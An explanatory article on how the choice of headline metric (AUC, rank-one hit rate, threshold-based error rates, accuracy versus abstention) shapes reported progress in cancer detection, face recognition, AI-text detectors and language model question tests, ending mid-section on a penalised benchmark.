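# Choosing which error metric to headline when reporting AI progress

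## Scores, thresholds and the errors they produce

A headline metric is the figure that a report, chart or announcement puts first. For an AI system, it is usually an error rate, a success rate or a number computed from such rates. The choice of metric matters because people follow AI progress mostly through these figures, and several correct figures can give quite different impressions of the same system.

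The recent RARE25 contest asked research teams for software that spots early cancerous change in images from patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet's lining that raises the risk of cancer. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report that the winning system had an area under the ROC curve of 0.920, a common measure of detection on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They also tested each system when set to catch 90% of the abnormal images, with 100 normal images for every abnormal one, the ratio they expect in routine check-ups. At that setting, 3.5% of the winner's alarms were right. A hospital manager who saw only the 0.920 would expect the system to perform well and would not know that a doctor using it at the tested setting would meet 27 or 28 false alarms for every correct one.

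### From score to decision

Both figures come from the same raw output. Most systems that sort things into two classes first produce a score, which is higher when the system finds stronger signs of the class it looks for. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk on tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps for faces. The software finds the face in each of two photographs, turns each face into a template (a list of numbers that summarises it), compares the templates and returns a similarity score. The system then classifies the faces as the same person if the score is at or above a threshold, and as different people if it is below. The system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy.

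Scores from different algorithms have no common unit. Grother gives the results of four algorithms on photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm returned 6,803.72 and another 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score that high. An algorithm from 2014 returned 0.562, which is higher than 0.4118, but the match failed because about one in 500 comparisons between different people would reach that score. A score therefore means little unless we know how often comparisons between different people reach it.

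That measurement yields two error rates. For a threshold *t*:

- The false positive rate is the share of true negatives that score *t* or more, and so get through wrongly.
- The false negative rate is the share of true positives that score below *t*, and so go missing.

If the owner raises *t*, some items that used to pass now fail, and no item that used to fail now passes. The false positive rate therefore falls or stays the same, while the false negative rate rises or stays the same. Lowering *t* does the reverse. Only a change in the scores, through a better algorithm or better images, can reduce both rates.

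Age checks show how large the trade-off between the two kinds of error can be. Here the score is an estimated age in years and the threshold is a "challenge age", below which a shop or website asks for proof. In its 2014 test of age estimation software, NIST found that a 17-year-old had a 29% chance of passing for 21 with the most accurate algorithm. A threshold strict enough to catch 98% of underage people would also have turned away 39% of those over 21. NIST now quotes a milder-sounding figure from that test, a mean absolute error of 4.3 years, which is the average distance between estimated and true age. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) report in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that the best figure on the same kind of visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years by 2024. They warn against using it to judge age checks, since an average of all errors does not show how many young people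 the software takes for much older. For that purpose NIST publishes false positive rates that specify both the person's own age and the challenge age, and a rate is incomplete without both.

The cancer figures also depend on prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive. In a set of 10,100 images, 100 of them abnormal, a system that catches 90% of the abnormal images raises 90 correct alarms. If 3.5% of all its alarms are correct, it must raise about 2,570 alarms. About 2,480 of the 10,000 normal images therefore set one off, a false positive rate of about 25%. On the contest's full test set, where about one image in eight was abnormal, 32% of the same system's alarms were correct at the same 90% catch rate, and its false positive rate was again roughly a quarter. Nearly all of the difference between 3.5% and 32% therefore comes from the difference in prevalence.

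Anyone who knows both error rates and the prevalence can work out the share of correct alarms, as above. The error rates also carry over to a clinic with a different prevalence, as long as the patients within each class are similar, whereas the share of correct alarms does not. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) therefore goes too far when it calls the error rates irrelevant to the choice of treatment. Its argument is that they give the chance of a wrong result for a patient whose condition is known, while a doctor knows the result and needs to infer the condition. This criticism does apply to a report that gives the error rates without the prevalence, because its readers cannot calculate the share of correct alarms.

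### The trade-off curve and its operating points

Each threshold setting gives one pair of error rates, called an operating point. Plotting the pairs for every possible threshold produces the trade-off curve, which has two common forms that contain the same information. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positives caught against the false positive rate, so better systems lie towards the top left. The detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots the share of positives missed against the false positive rate, so better systems lie towards the bottom left. DET plots normally use logarithmic axes, which give the step from 1 false positive in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as much room as the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. On a linear scale, the strict end of the curve, where many systems have to operate, would take up very little of the plot.

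The right threshold for a system depends on how it will be used. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and checks each photograph against a database of existing holders to catch fraud. Its staff can review ten cases an hour, or 240 a day if they work around the clock. The office would therefore set its threshold so that about 2.4% of searches for honest applicants raise a false alarm, and accept whatever share of frauds it then missed. A detective with a single photograph from a bank robbery could instead set the threshold to zero and review every candidate the software returns. With the same software, the two users could correctly report very different miss rates.

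Evaluators can't plot the full curve for some systems. A product that returns only a verdict has one operating point, and one with "high", "medium" and "low" settings has three. When Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors of AI-written text, it used each product's verdict at the default setting, so the vendors had in effect chosen the points that Epoch compared. Two of the products sometimes returned "Mixed", which Epoch chose to count as a miss when the passage was AI-written.

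Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, instead set the threshold according to the user's tolerance for error. Their "policy cap" limits one type of error for every detector, for example by requiring a false positive rate of at most 0.005, or one human-written passage wrongly flagged in 200. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram met that cap without losing accuracy. BFI's research brief on this work, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), describes a second comparison, in which each detector runs at the threshold that maximises the share of AI text caught minus the share of human text flagged. This rule gives equal weight to a percentage point of human text flagged and a percentage point of AI text missed, which a university disciplining students would be unlikely to accept.

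### Three kinds of rank metric

A threshold-based rate counts errors at a stated cut-off. A rank metric depends only on order, which can mean the right answer's place in a list of candidates, the order of positives relative to negatives, or a system's place on a leaderboard.

Candidate rank applies to searches. Grother's talk shows a face search that returns eight people with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. An investigator reviews all eight, but an automatic system with a threshold of 3.0 acts only on the first, because the second scored 2.998. If the second candidate were the right person, the investigator would find them and the automatic system would miss them. The usual summary of such lists is the rank-one hit rate, the share of searches that put the right person at the top. As Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka point out, it counts a weak hit the same as a strong one. It also leaves out searches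 for people who are not in the database, so it includes no false positives. NIST's face recognition tests report both rank-based and threshold-based figures for this reason.

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half. Computing it requires no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing systems whose scores run on different scales. However, it averages the true positive rate over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, including rates that no user would tolerate. Jaspers and colleagues conclude from their contest that such threshold-free figures can hide differences that matter in the clinic, and they want results at a stated operating point reported alongside them.

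Rankings can change with the metric used to sort them. In the cancer contest, the winning team led a team from the University of Tokyo by 17% on the share of alarms that were correct and by 0.3% on the area under the ROC curve. But it trailed by 9% on the area under the curve that plots the share of alarms that were correct against the share of positives caught. In age estimation, Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* put Yoti first on mean error for ages 13 to 16 and Idemia first on false positives at a challenge age of 25 in two sets of photographs.

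### Two systems whose curves cross

When one system's trade-off curve is better than another's along its whole length, that system ranks higher at every operating point and on area under the curve, so the choice of metric changes only the apparent size of the gap. When the curves cross, the choice of metric can also change which system ranks higher.

Here is an invented case. Two detectors, A and B, score the same twenty essays, ten machine-written (M) and ten human-written (H). Sorted from the highest score to the lowest, the essays come out like this:

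| Detector | Essays from highest score to lowest |
|---|---|
| A | M M M M M M M H H H H H H M M M H H H H |
| B | M M M H M M M M M M H M H H H H H H H H |

Machine-written essays are the positives. Moving the threshold down each row, and stopping where a detector has caught all it can for a given number of false positives, gives these operating points:

| Human essays wrongly flagged | False positive rate | A's false negative rate | B's false negative rate |
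|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Detector A is much better for a university that will not accept a single false accusation. An editor who rereads every flagged essay anyway, and can tolerate one or two false alarms, should choose B.

The area under the curve is the share of the 100 pairs of one machine-written and one human-written essay in which the machine-written essay scores higher. With A, the top seven machine essays each outscore all ten human ones, which makes 70 pairs, and the other three each outscore four, which adds 12, so the area is 0.82. With B, the count is 30 plus 54 plus 8, so the area is 0.92. B's area is larger because its lead at false positive rates from 10% to 60% adds 0.14, while A's lead below 10% adds only 0.04. The area includes both ranges, even though the university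 will only ever operate below 10%.

B does badly at strict thresholds only because one human essay gets a very high score. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka give the same explanation for crossing curves in face recognition, where algorithms differ in how many extreme scores they give to pairs of different people. These scores are rare, so small tests measure their frequency poorly. A detector with a true false positive rate of 20% has about a one in nine chance of flagging none of ten human essays. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.005, a tester would need about 600 human passages with no false positives.

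Now suppose B is next year's version of A. A developer could use the same forty scores to report the change in four ways. The area under the curve rises from 0.82 to 0.92. At a 10% false positive rate, the miss rate falls by two thirds, from 30% to 10%. With no false positives allowed, the miss rate more than doubles, and at a 60% false positive rate it stays the same.

A headline metric reports only one point on a trade-off curve, or one summary of the whole curve. In this example, a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell the direction of change. Where the curves do not cross, the reader may lose less, perhaps only the pace of improvement, but cannot tell from the headline alone which case applies. The same problem arises where nobody draws a curve. If a chatbot may decline a question, or an agent gets several attempts at a task, someone has to decide what counts as an error before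 calculating an error rate.

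## Face recognition: rank-based and threshold-based error rates

In 2018 NIST tested face search software from most of the industry and compared it with the best software of 2013. The best 2018 algorithm made about one eighteenth as many misses when a miss meant that the right person was not at the top of the list, and about one sixth as many when it meant that the right person scored below a strict threshold. NIST published both results in its technical report but only the larger gain in its public announcement.

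### What NIST tested

Developers sent NIST 127 algorithms as finished software, and NIST ran them on photographs that the developers had never seen. The main collection held 26.6 million police mugshots of 12.3 million people. NIST also used smaller sets of webcam pictures, press and amateur photographs, and faces cut from surveillance video.

For the mugshot trials, NIST built galleries (the databases that the software searches) of between 640,000 and 12 million people. It then ran 154,549 searches for people in the gallery, using a different photograph of each, and 331,254 searches for people who were not in it. Many academic tests leave out the second kind of search. Grother and colleagues call this bad practice, partly because a developer who knows that every search has a match in the gallery can exploit that.

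The two kinds of search give two error rates:

- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people in which the right person comes back too far down the list or with a score below the threshold.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for absent people that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold.

NIST matched these rates to two uses. One is investigation, like the detective's search described earlier, in which a person reviews a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50. With the threshold at zero, every search returns someone and the FPIR is 100%. The important measure is how often the right person appears in the list, or at its top, so NIST reports miss rates at ranks 1, 20 and 50.

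In identification, a threshold determines which searches produce a candidate. Most searches should return nobody in the passport office's fraud check or a driving-licence office's search for duplicate applicants, so both need a high threshold. Nearly everyone who approaches a cruise ship's gate is a passenger, but the ship also needs a high threshold to keep strangers out. For these uses, NIST reports the miss rate at a stated false positive identification rate (FPIR). The strictest setting in its main tables is an FPIR of 0.001, or one false alarm in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database.

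### Eighteenfold or sixfold

To measure progress, NIST repeated its earlier test exactly, with the same gallery of 1.6 million people. Grother and colleagues give these results for the best algorithm of each year:

| What counts as a miss | October 2013 | June 2018 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold |
| Right person not first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold |
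| Right person below the threshold for an FPIR of 0.001 | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold |

At a looser FPIR of 0.01 the reduction was ninefold, so the gain shrinks as the threshold gets stricter. (In percentage points the order reverses, with a fall of 3.9 points at rank 1 and 8.1 at the strict threshold.)

NIST (2018) announced that face recognition software "got 20 times better at searching a database to find a matching ...". This figure is the ratio of the rank-1 failure rates, which NIST gave as 4% in 2014, when it published the earlier results, and 0.2% in 2018. The unrounded rates give a ratio of 17.8.

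The rounding matters less than the choice of metric. NIST's example of such a search was checking whether someone has applied for a visa or driving licence under a different name. An office doing this needs a threshold, and at the strict setting the gain was sixfold. Near the end of the announcement, NIST added that other algorithms sometimes beat the leader when users had to minimise false positives. The announcement gave no error rates for that case, so a licence official could not have learned from it that the improvement was much smaller for that kind of work.

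The metric also changed how widespread the progress looked. About 28 developers beat the best 2013 algorithm at rank 1, but only about 19 beat it at a threshold. Grother and colleagues suggest this may be because papers on face recognition so often report the rank-1 rate. MegaFace, a large public benchmark of the time, used that rate as its main metric and included no searches for people absent from the database. Developers who tuned their software on such tests had little reason to work on weak matches.

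### Strong and weak matches

The right person only has to outscore every stranger in that one search to count as a hit at rank 1. At an FPIR of 0.001, they have to reach a fixed threshold, which the best-scoring stranger reaches in only one search in 1,000.

Suppose that threshold is 0.70. A photograph of a man, taken 15 years after his enrolled mugshot, scores 0.62 against it, and the best-scoring stranger in the gallery scores 0.55. The man ranks first, so an investigator finds him and the search counts as a hit at rank 1. A licence office with its threshold at 0.70 gets no candidates, so the same search counts as a miss. Now suppose an older algorithm had given the man only 0.50, below the stranger. The improvement from 0.50 to 0.62 improves the rank-1 rate but leaves the threshold-based rate unchanged. A further increase to 0.72 would improve the threshold-based rate but leave the rank-1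 rate unchanged.

In 2018, Microsoft's leading algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.45% of searches on a gallery of 12 million people, or about 700 of 154,549. With the threshold set for a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.001, it missed the right person in 15.8% of searches, or about 24,400. So in at least 23,700 searches, it put the right person first but with a score below the threshold.

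Microsoft's algorithm had the lowest miss rate at rank 1 but not at the strict threshold, where Yitu's algorithm missed 12.4% and SIAT-1 missed 10.7%. An office that bought Microsoft's algorithm because of its rank-1 result and used it to look for duplicate licences would have missed about 50% more cases than with SIAT-1.

NIST tested new versions four months later and published the results in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019). On the same 12 million people, the miss rates of three developers changed as follows:

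| Developer | Rank 1, June to October 2018 | FPIR of 0.001, June to October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 3.20% to 0.31% | 20.0% to 5.8% |
| Microsoft | 0.45% to 0.52% | 15.8% to 15.6% |
| Yitu | 0.55% to 0.55% | 12.4% to 11.1% |

NEC cut its error rate tenfold by one metric and between threefold and fourfold by the other. Yitu did not improve at rank 1 but cut its misses at the threshold by a tenth. Microsoft got slightly worse at rank 1 and slightly better at the threshold, although Microsoft and NEC each entered different versions for the two metrics.

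Ageing explains many of the weak matches. NIST enrolled the oldest photograph of each of 3.1 million people and searched with later ones. With photographs up to two years apart, the June version of Microsoft's algorithm missed 0.3% at rank 1 and 2.7% at an FPIR of 0.001. With photographs 14 to 18 years apart, those rates rose to 1.6% and 25.9%. An investigator would hardly have noticed the effect of ageing, but an automatic system would have lost a quarter of its matches. NEC's October algorithm missed only 2.7% at the same FPIR after 14 to 18 years, so better software could prevent most of that loss.

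### Twins and wrong labels

The threshold has to be set according to the highest scores between different people, and some of those people are twins. When NIST enrolled one twin and searched for the other, their similarity score was often above even the threshold for an FPIR of 0.001. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* estimates that the mugshot collection includes hundreds of thousands of twins. If more than one in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery involves someone whose twin is, software that confuses twins can reach an FPIR of 0.001 only with a threshold above many of the twins' scores, which also excludes many correct but weaker matches.

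Wrong labels have the same effect. For two algorithms, Grother and colleagues examined all 330 or so false positives that remained at an FPIR of 0.001. About 46% were actually correct matches, because the database listed the same person under two identities. The researchers could not decide about another 33%, and were sure that the two people were different in only about 20%. The true FPIR at that setting was therefore about half the stated rate, or lower.

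Wrong labels in the database make the sixfold gain less certain. When two photographs of one person are listed as two people, a better algorithm still gives them a higher score, so these errors raise its threshold more than a worse algorithm's. Grother and colleagues suspect such errors in the older photographs they used to compare 2013 with 2018. If they are right, the 2018 miss rate of 1.6% is too high for a true FPIR of 0.001, and the gain at that setting was probably more than sixfold, though only a test with corrected labels could show how much more.

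Bad data also affects the rank-1 rate. Some searches for enrolled people could never succeed because the label was wrong or the "face" was part of a tattoo. Correcting for these lowers Microsoft's miss rate on 12 million people from 0.45% to 0.27% at rank 1, but only from 15.8% to 15.6% at the strict threshold. A few hundred bad photographs can account for much of an error rate that is already small.

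### How the gap narrowed

Over the following five years the threshold-based rate improved faster. NIST's *recognito_002*, a report card for an algorithm that the company Recognito submitted in November 2023, also lists the lowest miss rates of any algorithm on 1.6 million mugshots, which were 0.08% at rank 1 and 0.11% at an FPIR of 0.001. The best 2018 results on a gallery of that size were 0.23% and 1.6%, so the rank-1 rate fell about threefold and the threshold-based rate about fifteenfold. These ratios are rough because the 2018 figures come from the older set of photographs and NIST has since removed stray images from the newer set. Even so, the best algorithms by then produced few weak matches on mugshots.

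The gap remained wider for other algorithms and for harder photographs. Recognito's algorithm placed fourth on rank-1 misses and 13th on misses at the threshold when it searched visa photographs using pictures taken at the border. When it searched mugshots using side views of the face, its miss rate was 6.0% at rank 1 and 14.5% at an FPIR of 0.001.

Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, in which the vendor restates NIST's March 2023 results, has a similar example from immigration kiosks, where people often look down at a screen. Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 5.1% of people at rank 1, compared with 3.9% for its best rival. At the threshold for an FPIR of 0.003, it missed 24.1%, compared with the rival's 4.8%. A buyer who compared only the rank-1 rates would not see this fivefold difference.

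News reports often omit the threshold. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in early 2023 that the vendor Idemia had "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces". The 12 million is the size of the gallery, not the number of searches. The 99.88% corresponds to the miss rate of 0.12% at an FPIR of 0.003 that Neurotechnology gives for the best rival on that gallery.

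Some of the ninetyfold fall from the 10.7% of June 2018 to this 0.12% would come from a change of threshold. The 2018 figure used an FPIR of 0.001, which is stricter than the 0.003 used here. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes how one NEC algorithm's miss rate stayed fairly flat until the threshold allowed only about one false alarm in 400 searches, and then rose quickly. An FPIR of 0.003, or one in 333, is slightly more lenient than the point where that rise began.

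### Near-human accuracy at a loose threshold

Verification compares one photograph with another, as a phone or a passport gate does. Testers call its false positive rate the false match rate, the share of photo pairs showing different people that the software accepts as a match.

The best-known early benchmark for verification was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs of public figures. In 2014 Facebook researchers used results on it to support the subtitle of their DeepFace paper, "closing the gap to human-level performance in face verification". *Face Recognition Vendor Test* calls the benchmark an easy task because its metric was in effect the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false matches are equally frequent.

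A system that is 97% accurate at that threshold accepts 3% of pairs of different people. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, 30,000 times lower. If police used the system to search a gallery of 1.6 million people at the same 3% threshold, each search would wrongly match about 48,000 people. Near-human accuracy on this benchmark therefore did not show that the software was ready for phones, borders or large databases.

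### Whether verification has slowed down

NIST's own verification test is far stricter, but it may now have a similar problem. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), who works for the face recognition software vendor ROC, compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. Errors on mugshots had hardly changed. But errors had fallen by about a third when matching visa photographs to border photographs, by about a quarter when matching border photographs to kiosk photographs, and by more than two thirds for faces turned more than 45 degrees to the side.

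More recent figures show less progress on the harder photographs. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) restates NIST's results from March 2023 and from 19 October 2026. The lowest miss rates at each date were:

| Photographs compared | False match rate | March 2023 | October 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.21% | 0.20% | 5% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.19% | none |
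| Visa and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 0.14% | 12.5% |
| Visa and border, face turned 45 degrees or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.31% | 0.24% | 23% |
| Border and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.32% | 0.28% | 12.5% |
| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.94% | 3.34% | 15% |

Klare reported a reduction of more than two thirds in errors on turned faces, while the reduction here is 23%. Klare's older group ended in spring 2022, a year before the first column here, and Klare compared groups of ten algorithms, not the single best. Either much of the gain had come by March 2023, or other developers have since caught up with the leader. In both cases, the lowest error rates have fallen slowly since March 2023. Klare's chart also shows errors falling rapidly from 2017 to 2022 and more slowly from 2023. At these thresholds the slowdown seems real, and it is not confined to mugshots.

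Klare suspects that this happens because the mugshot test is saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best systems. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the leading algorithms have almost identical miss rates, but they still differ a good deal in NIST's search tests. Klare therefore proposes measuring verification at false match rates of one in 10 million and one in 100 million.

A search test is stricter because searching a gallery of N people usually takes N comparisons, so the FPIR is roughly N times the false match rate when that product is small. An FPIR of 0.001 on 1.6 million people corresponds to a false match rate of about 6 in 10 billion, which is 16,000 times stricter than the mugshot verification test and 16 times stricter than the tighter of Klare's two proposals.

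This comparison also shows that the threshold can't explain most of the remaining mugshot errors. The best search algorithm of 2023 missed 0.11% at that very strict setting, while the best verification algorithm of 2026 misses 0.20% at a much looser one. The two tests use different selections of mugshots, so the more likely cause is the photographs or their labels.

Ageing doesn't seem to be the cause either. In October 2026, the median algorithm missed 0.61% of mugshots taken 12 or more years apart, against 0.44% of mugshots in general, but the best algorithms missed 0.19% and 0.20%. Their remaining misses are probably a small group of pairs that no algorithm can match, because the label is wrong or one photograph is unusable. Klare asks whether the ten best algorithms all fail on the same pairs, and suggests that NIST examine the remaining errors by eye, as it did in 2018. If most of the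 failures are wrong labels, 0.20% would be close to the lowest miss rate that any software could legitimately achieve on this test.

Twins are another of Klare's suggestions, but they can hardly affect the present test. In a set of a million people, about 3% of them twins, at most about three in 100 million pairs of different people would be twins, which is negligible beside a false match rate of one in 100,000. At a rate of one in 100 million, though, twins alone could account for all the permitted false matches. So could wrong labels, if 1% of the people appeared under two identities. Klare acknowledges that the stricter rates would need a great deal of data, and the data would also need to be much cleaner.

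An obvious objection to moving the threshold now is that the proposal comes from a vendor, Klare's company ROC, which has an interest in the answer. The old threshold has stopped showing progress, and progress may reappear at the new one. A month before the talk, Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post ‘best in the West’ accuracy on latest NIST FRTE* covered a company release that promoted ROC's places in NIST's tables.

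The objection would be decisive if NIST dropped the old figure or applied the new threshold only to new algorithms. It is weaker if NIST chooses the stricter rate because large databases need it and calculates it for old and new algorithms alike. Readers could then see that mugshot verification had stalled at one in 100,000 and check whether it had improved at one in 10 million. Both could be true, but neither would show that face recognition as a whole had stalled or kept its earlier pace.

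Results from one-to-many search suggest that some progress continues. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its errors in NIST's visa and border search test were more than 40% lower than with its 2025 algorithm. The company gave neither the error rates nor the FPIR, so the gain could be a fall from 1.0% to 0.6% or from 0.10% to 0.06%. For verification, however, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 that the leaders had barely changed since January, apart from a strong new entry by ROC.

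### What remained unsolved in 2026

In a June 2026 talk, Grother addressed whether face recognition is a solved problem. Grother said that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the enrolled photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is reasonable. The remaining errors come mostly from very poor photographs, long-term ageing, children and injuries.

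Grother tested this with a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked him first, with a high score, when the search photograph showed him in sunglasses or with his head turned 60 degrees. The 2026 algorithms could do the same from a full side view. A search with one of the photographs that still caused trouble ranked him first but with a low score. That result would help a detective, who looks at the top matches, but would fail in an automatic system, which accepts only high scores. Thousands of mugshot searches had the same outcome in 2018.

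False positives are a separate difficulty. Software still confuses twins, and very small or blurred images of different people can produce high scores. The false match rate at a single threshold also varies between populations. Grother showed one algorithm with a nominal rate of about one in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35 from the same region, the actual rate ranged from about one in 24,000 to about one in 1,550. Even a report that states its threshold may therefore give a false match rate that doesn't hold for the system's users.

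Klare asks whether vendors should get credit when their software flags a very poor photograph as unusable instead of trying to match it. NIST's 2018 rules count such a rejection as a miss if the person is enrolled, so software that rejects 2% of photographs and misses 1% of the rest has a miss rate of 2.98%. Grother and colleagues consider this right for a gate whose users want to get through, but wrong for visa fraud, where an applicant may submit a bad photograph on purpose and the office should treat a rejection like an alarm and investigate.

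## Answering or declining: accuracy and error rate on question tests

When a language model replies "I don't know", its testers face the same choice as with face recognition software that rejects a poor photograph: they have to decide whether the reply counts as an error. On a test of factual questions, nearly every reply is right, wrong or a decision not to answer. Accuracy, error rate and abstention rate (the share of questions declined) therefore sum to one. A headline accuracy of 40% fits a model that got the other 60% wrong, and it also fits a model that made no errors at all. (Refusing a harmful request is a separate matter, since the model may well have the answer.)

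### Confidence as a threshold

A model that may decline has an operating point, which is the minimum confidence at which it answers. Confidence is the model's estimated probability that its best answer is right. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model's confidence is 95% on 20 questions, 60% on another 20 and 10% on the remaining 60, and the model is right exactly as often as those figures imply.

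| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| every question | 37 | 63 | 0 |
| when its confidence exceeds 50% | 31 | 9 | 60 |
| when its confidence exceeds 75% | 19 | 1 | 80 |

The model is the same in all three rows. By accuracy, the first row looks best and the last worst, but moving from the first row to the second loses six right answers and avoids 54 wrong ones.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

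Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests push models towards the first row. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. These tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, raises the expected score.

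Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and models. A method that makes a model decline more often lowers its accuracy, so it looks like a step backwards. Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra tests for false statements would help much, because the best-known tests would still reward answering over declining. They checked ten of those and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors might get 5 or 6.

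*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, reports an experiment with a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they disagreed. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. The error rates below follow from the accuracy and penalised scores in the paper.

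| Model | Accuracy without and with the remedy | Error rate without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by seven points, and its number of errors fell by about two thirds. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy for all four models. The experiment does not measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from this incentive. OpenAI has itself released a model that declines to answer far more often than an older one.

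### The penalty rule

The proposed cure is to charge for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence level that the tester picks. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect this score from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is better than declining when its expected score is above zero. Multiplying that inequality by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*). The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*.

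A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points and 0.9 means 9 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which is an error; the 2026 version gives 3.) Ordinary accuracy is the case *t* = 0, with no penalty. For the invented model, the three rows of the table score −26, 22 and 18 with a penalty of 1, so answering only above 50% confidence scores best. With a penalty of 3, they score −152, 4 and 16, so the most cautious row scores best.

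Penalties of this kind are old, but Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can guess freely when there is no penalty for errors and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They also want this done to the tests that already dominate leaderboards.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares a small version of GPT-5 with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA. The last two columns here rescore the results in points per 100 questions.

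| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

The 75% error rate of o4-mini is 2.9 times the other model's 26%. On accuracy, o4-mini leads by two points, but it stays ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points. A penalty that small would suit a user who wants an answer even when it has a 4% chance of being right. Both models score below zero at both thresholds, so a model that declined every question would have beaten them.

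The phrase "hallucination rate" needs a definition because it can refer to different calculations. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives 26% for the newer model and 75% for o4-mini. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, which gives 33% and 99%. Dividing by the questions the model attempted gives 54% and 76%. o4-mini's rate is therefore about three times the newer model's by the first two definitions, but only 1.4 times by the third.

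In 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran the comparison again with default settings. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The researchers then told both models to make their best guess because only right answers would earn credit. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of questions and overtook o4-mini in accuracy, getting 21.8% right against 20.2%.

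In the rerun, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about six more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, roughly 9% of the extra guesses were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it had given without the instruction. This suggests that it would have answered most of the declined questions incorrectly. The older model had the higher accuracy score originally because it guessed more often.

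OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says that a model should ideally give many right answers and as few wrong ones as possible. OpenAI's researchers did not design the test as a contest in accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues say that developers often headline accuracy anyway, and they cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

### Rankings under a penalty

Artificial Analysis runs a test, *AA-Omniscience*, whose headline score penalises wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, from law to software. Each model is instructed to answer only if it is confident. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the penalty rule at *t* = 0.5. A nearly right answer, such as "25" where the source has 24.8, scores 0, the same as declining.

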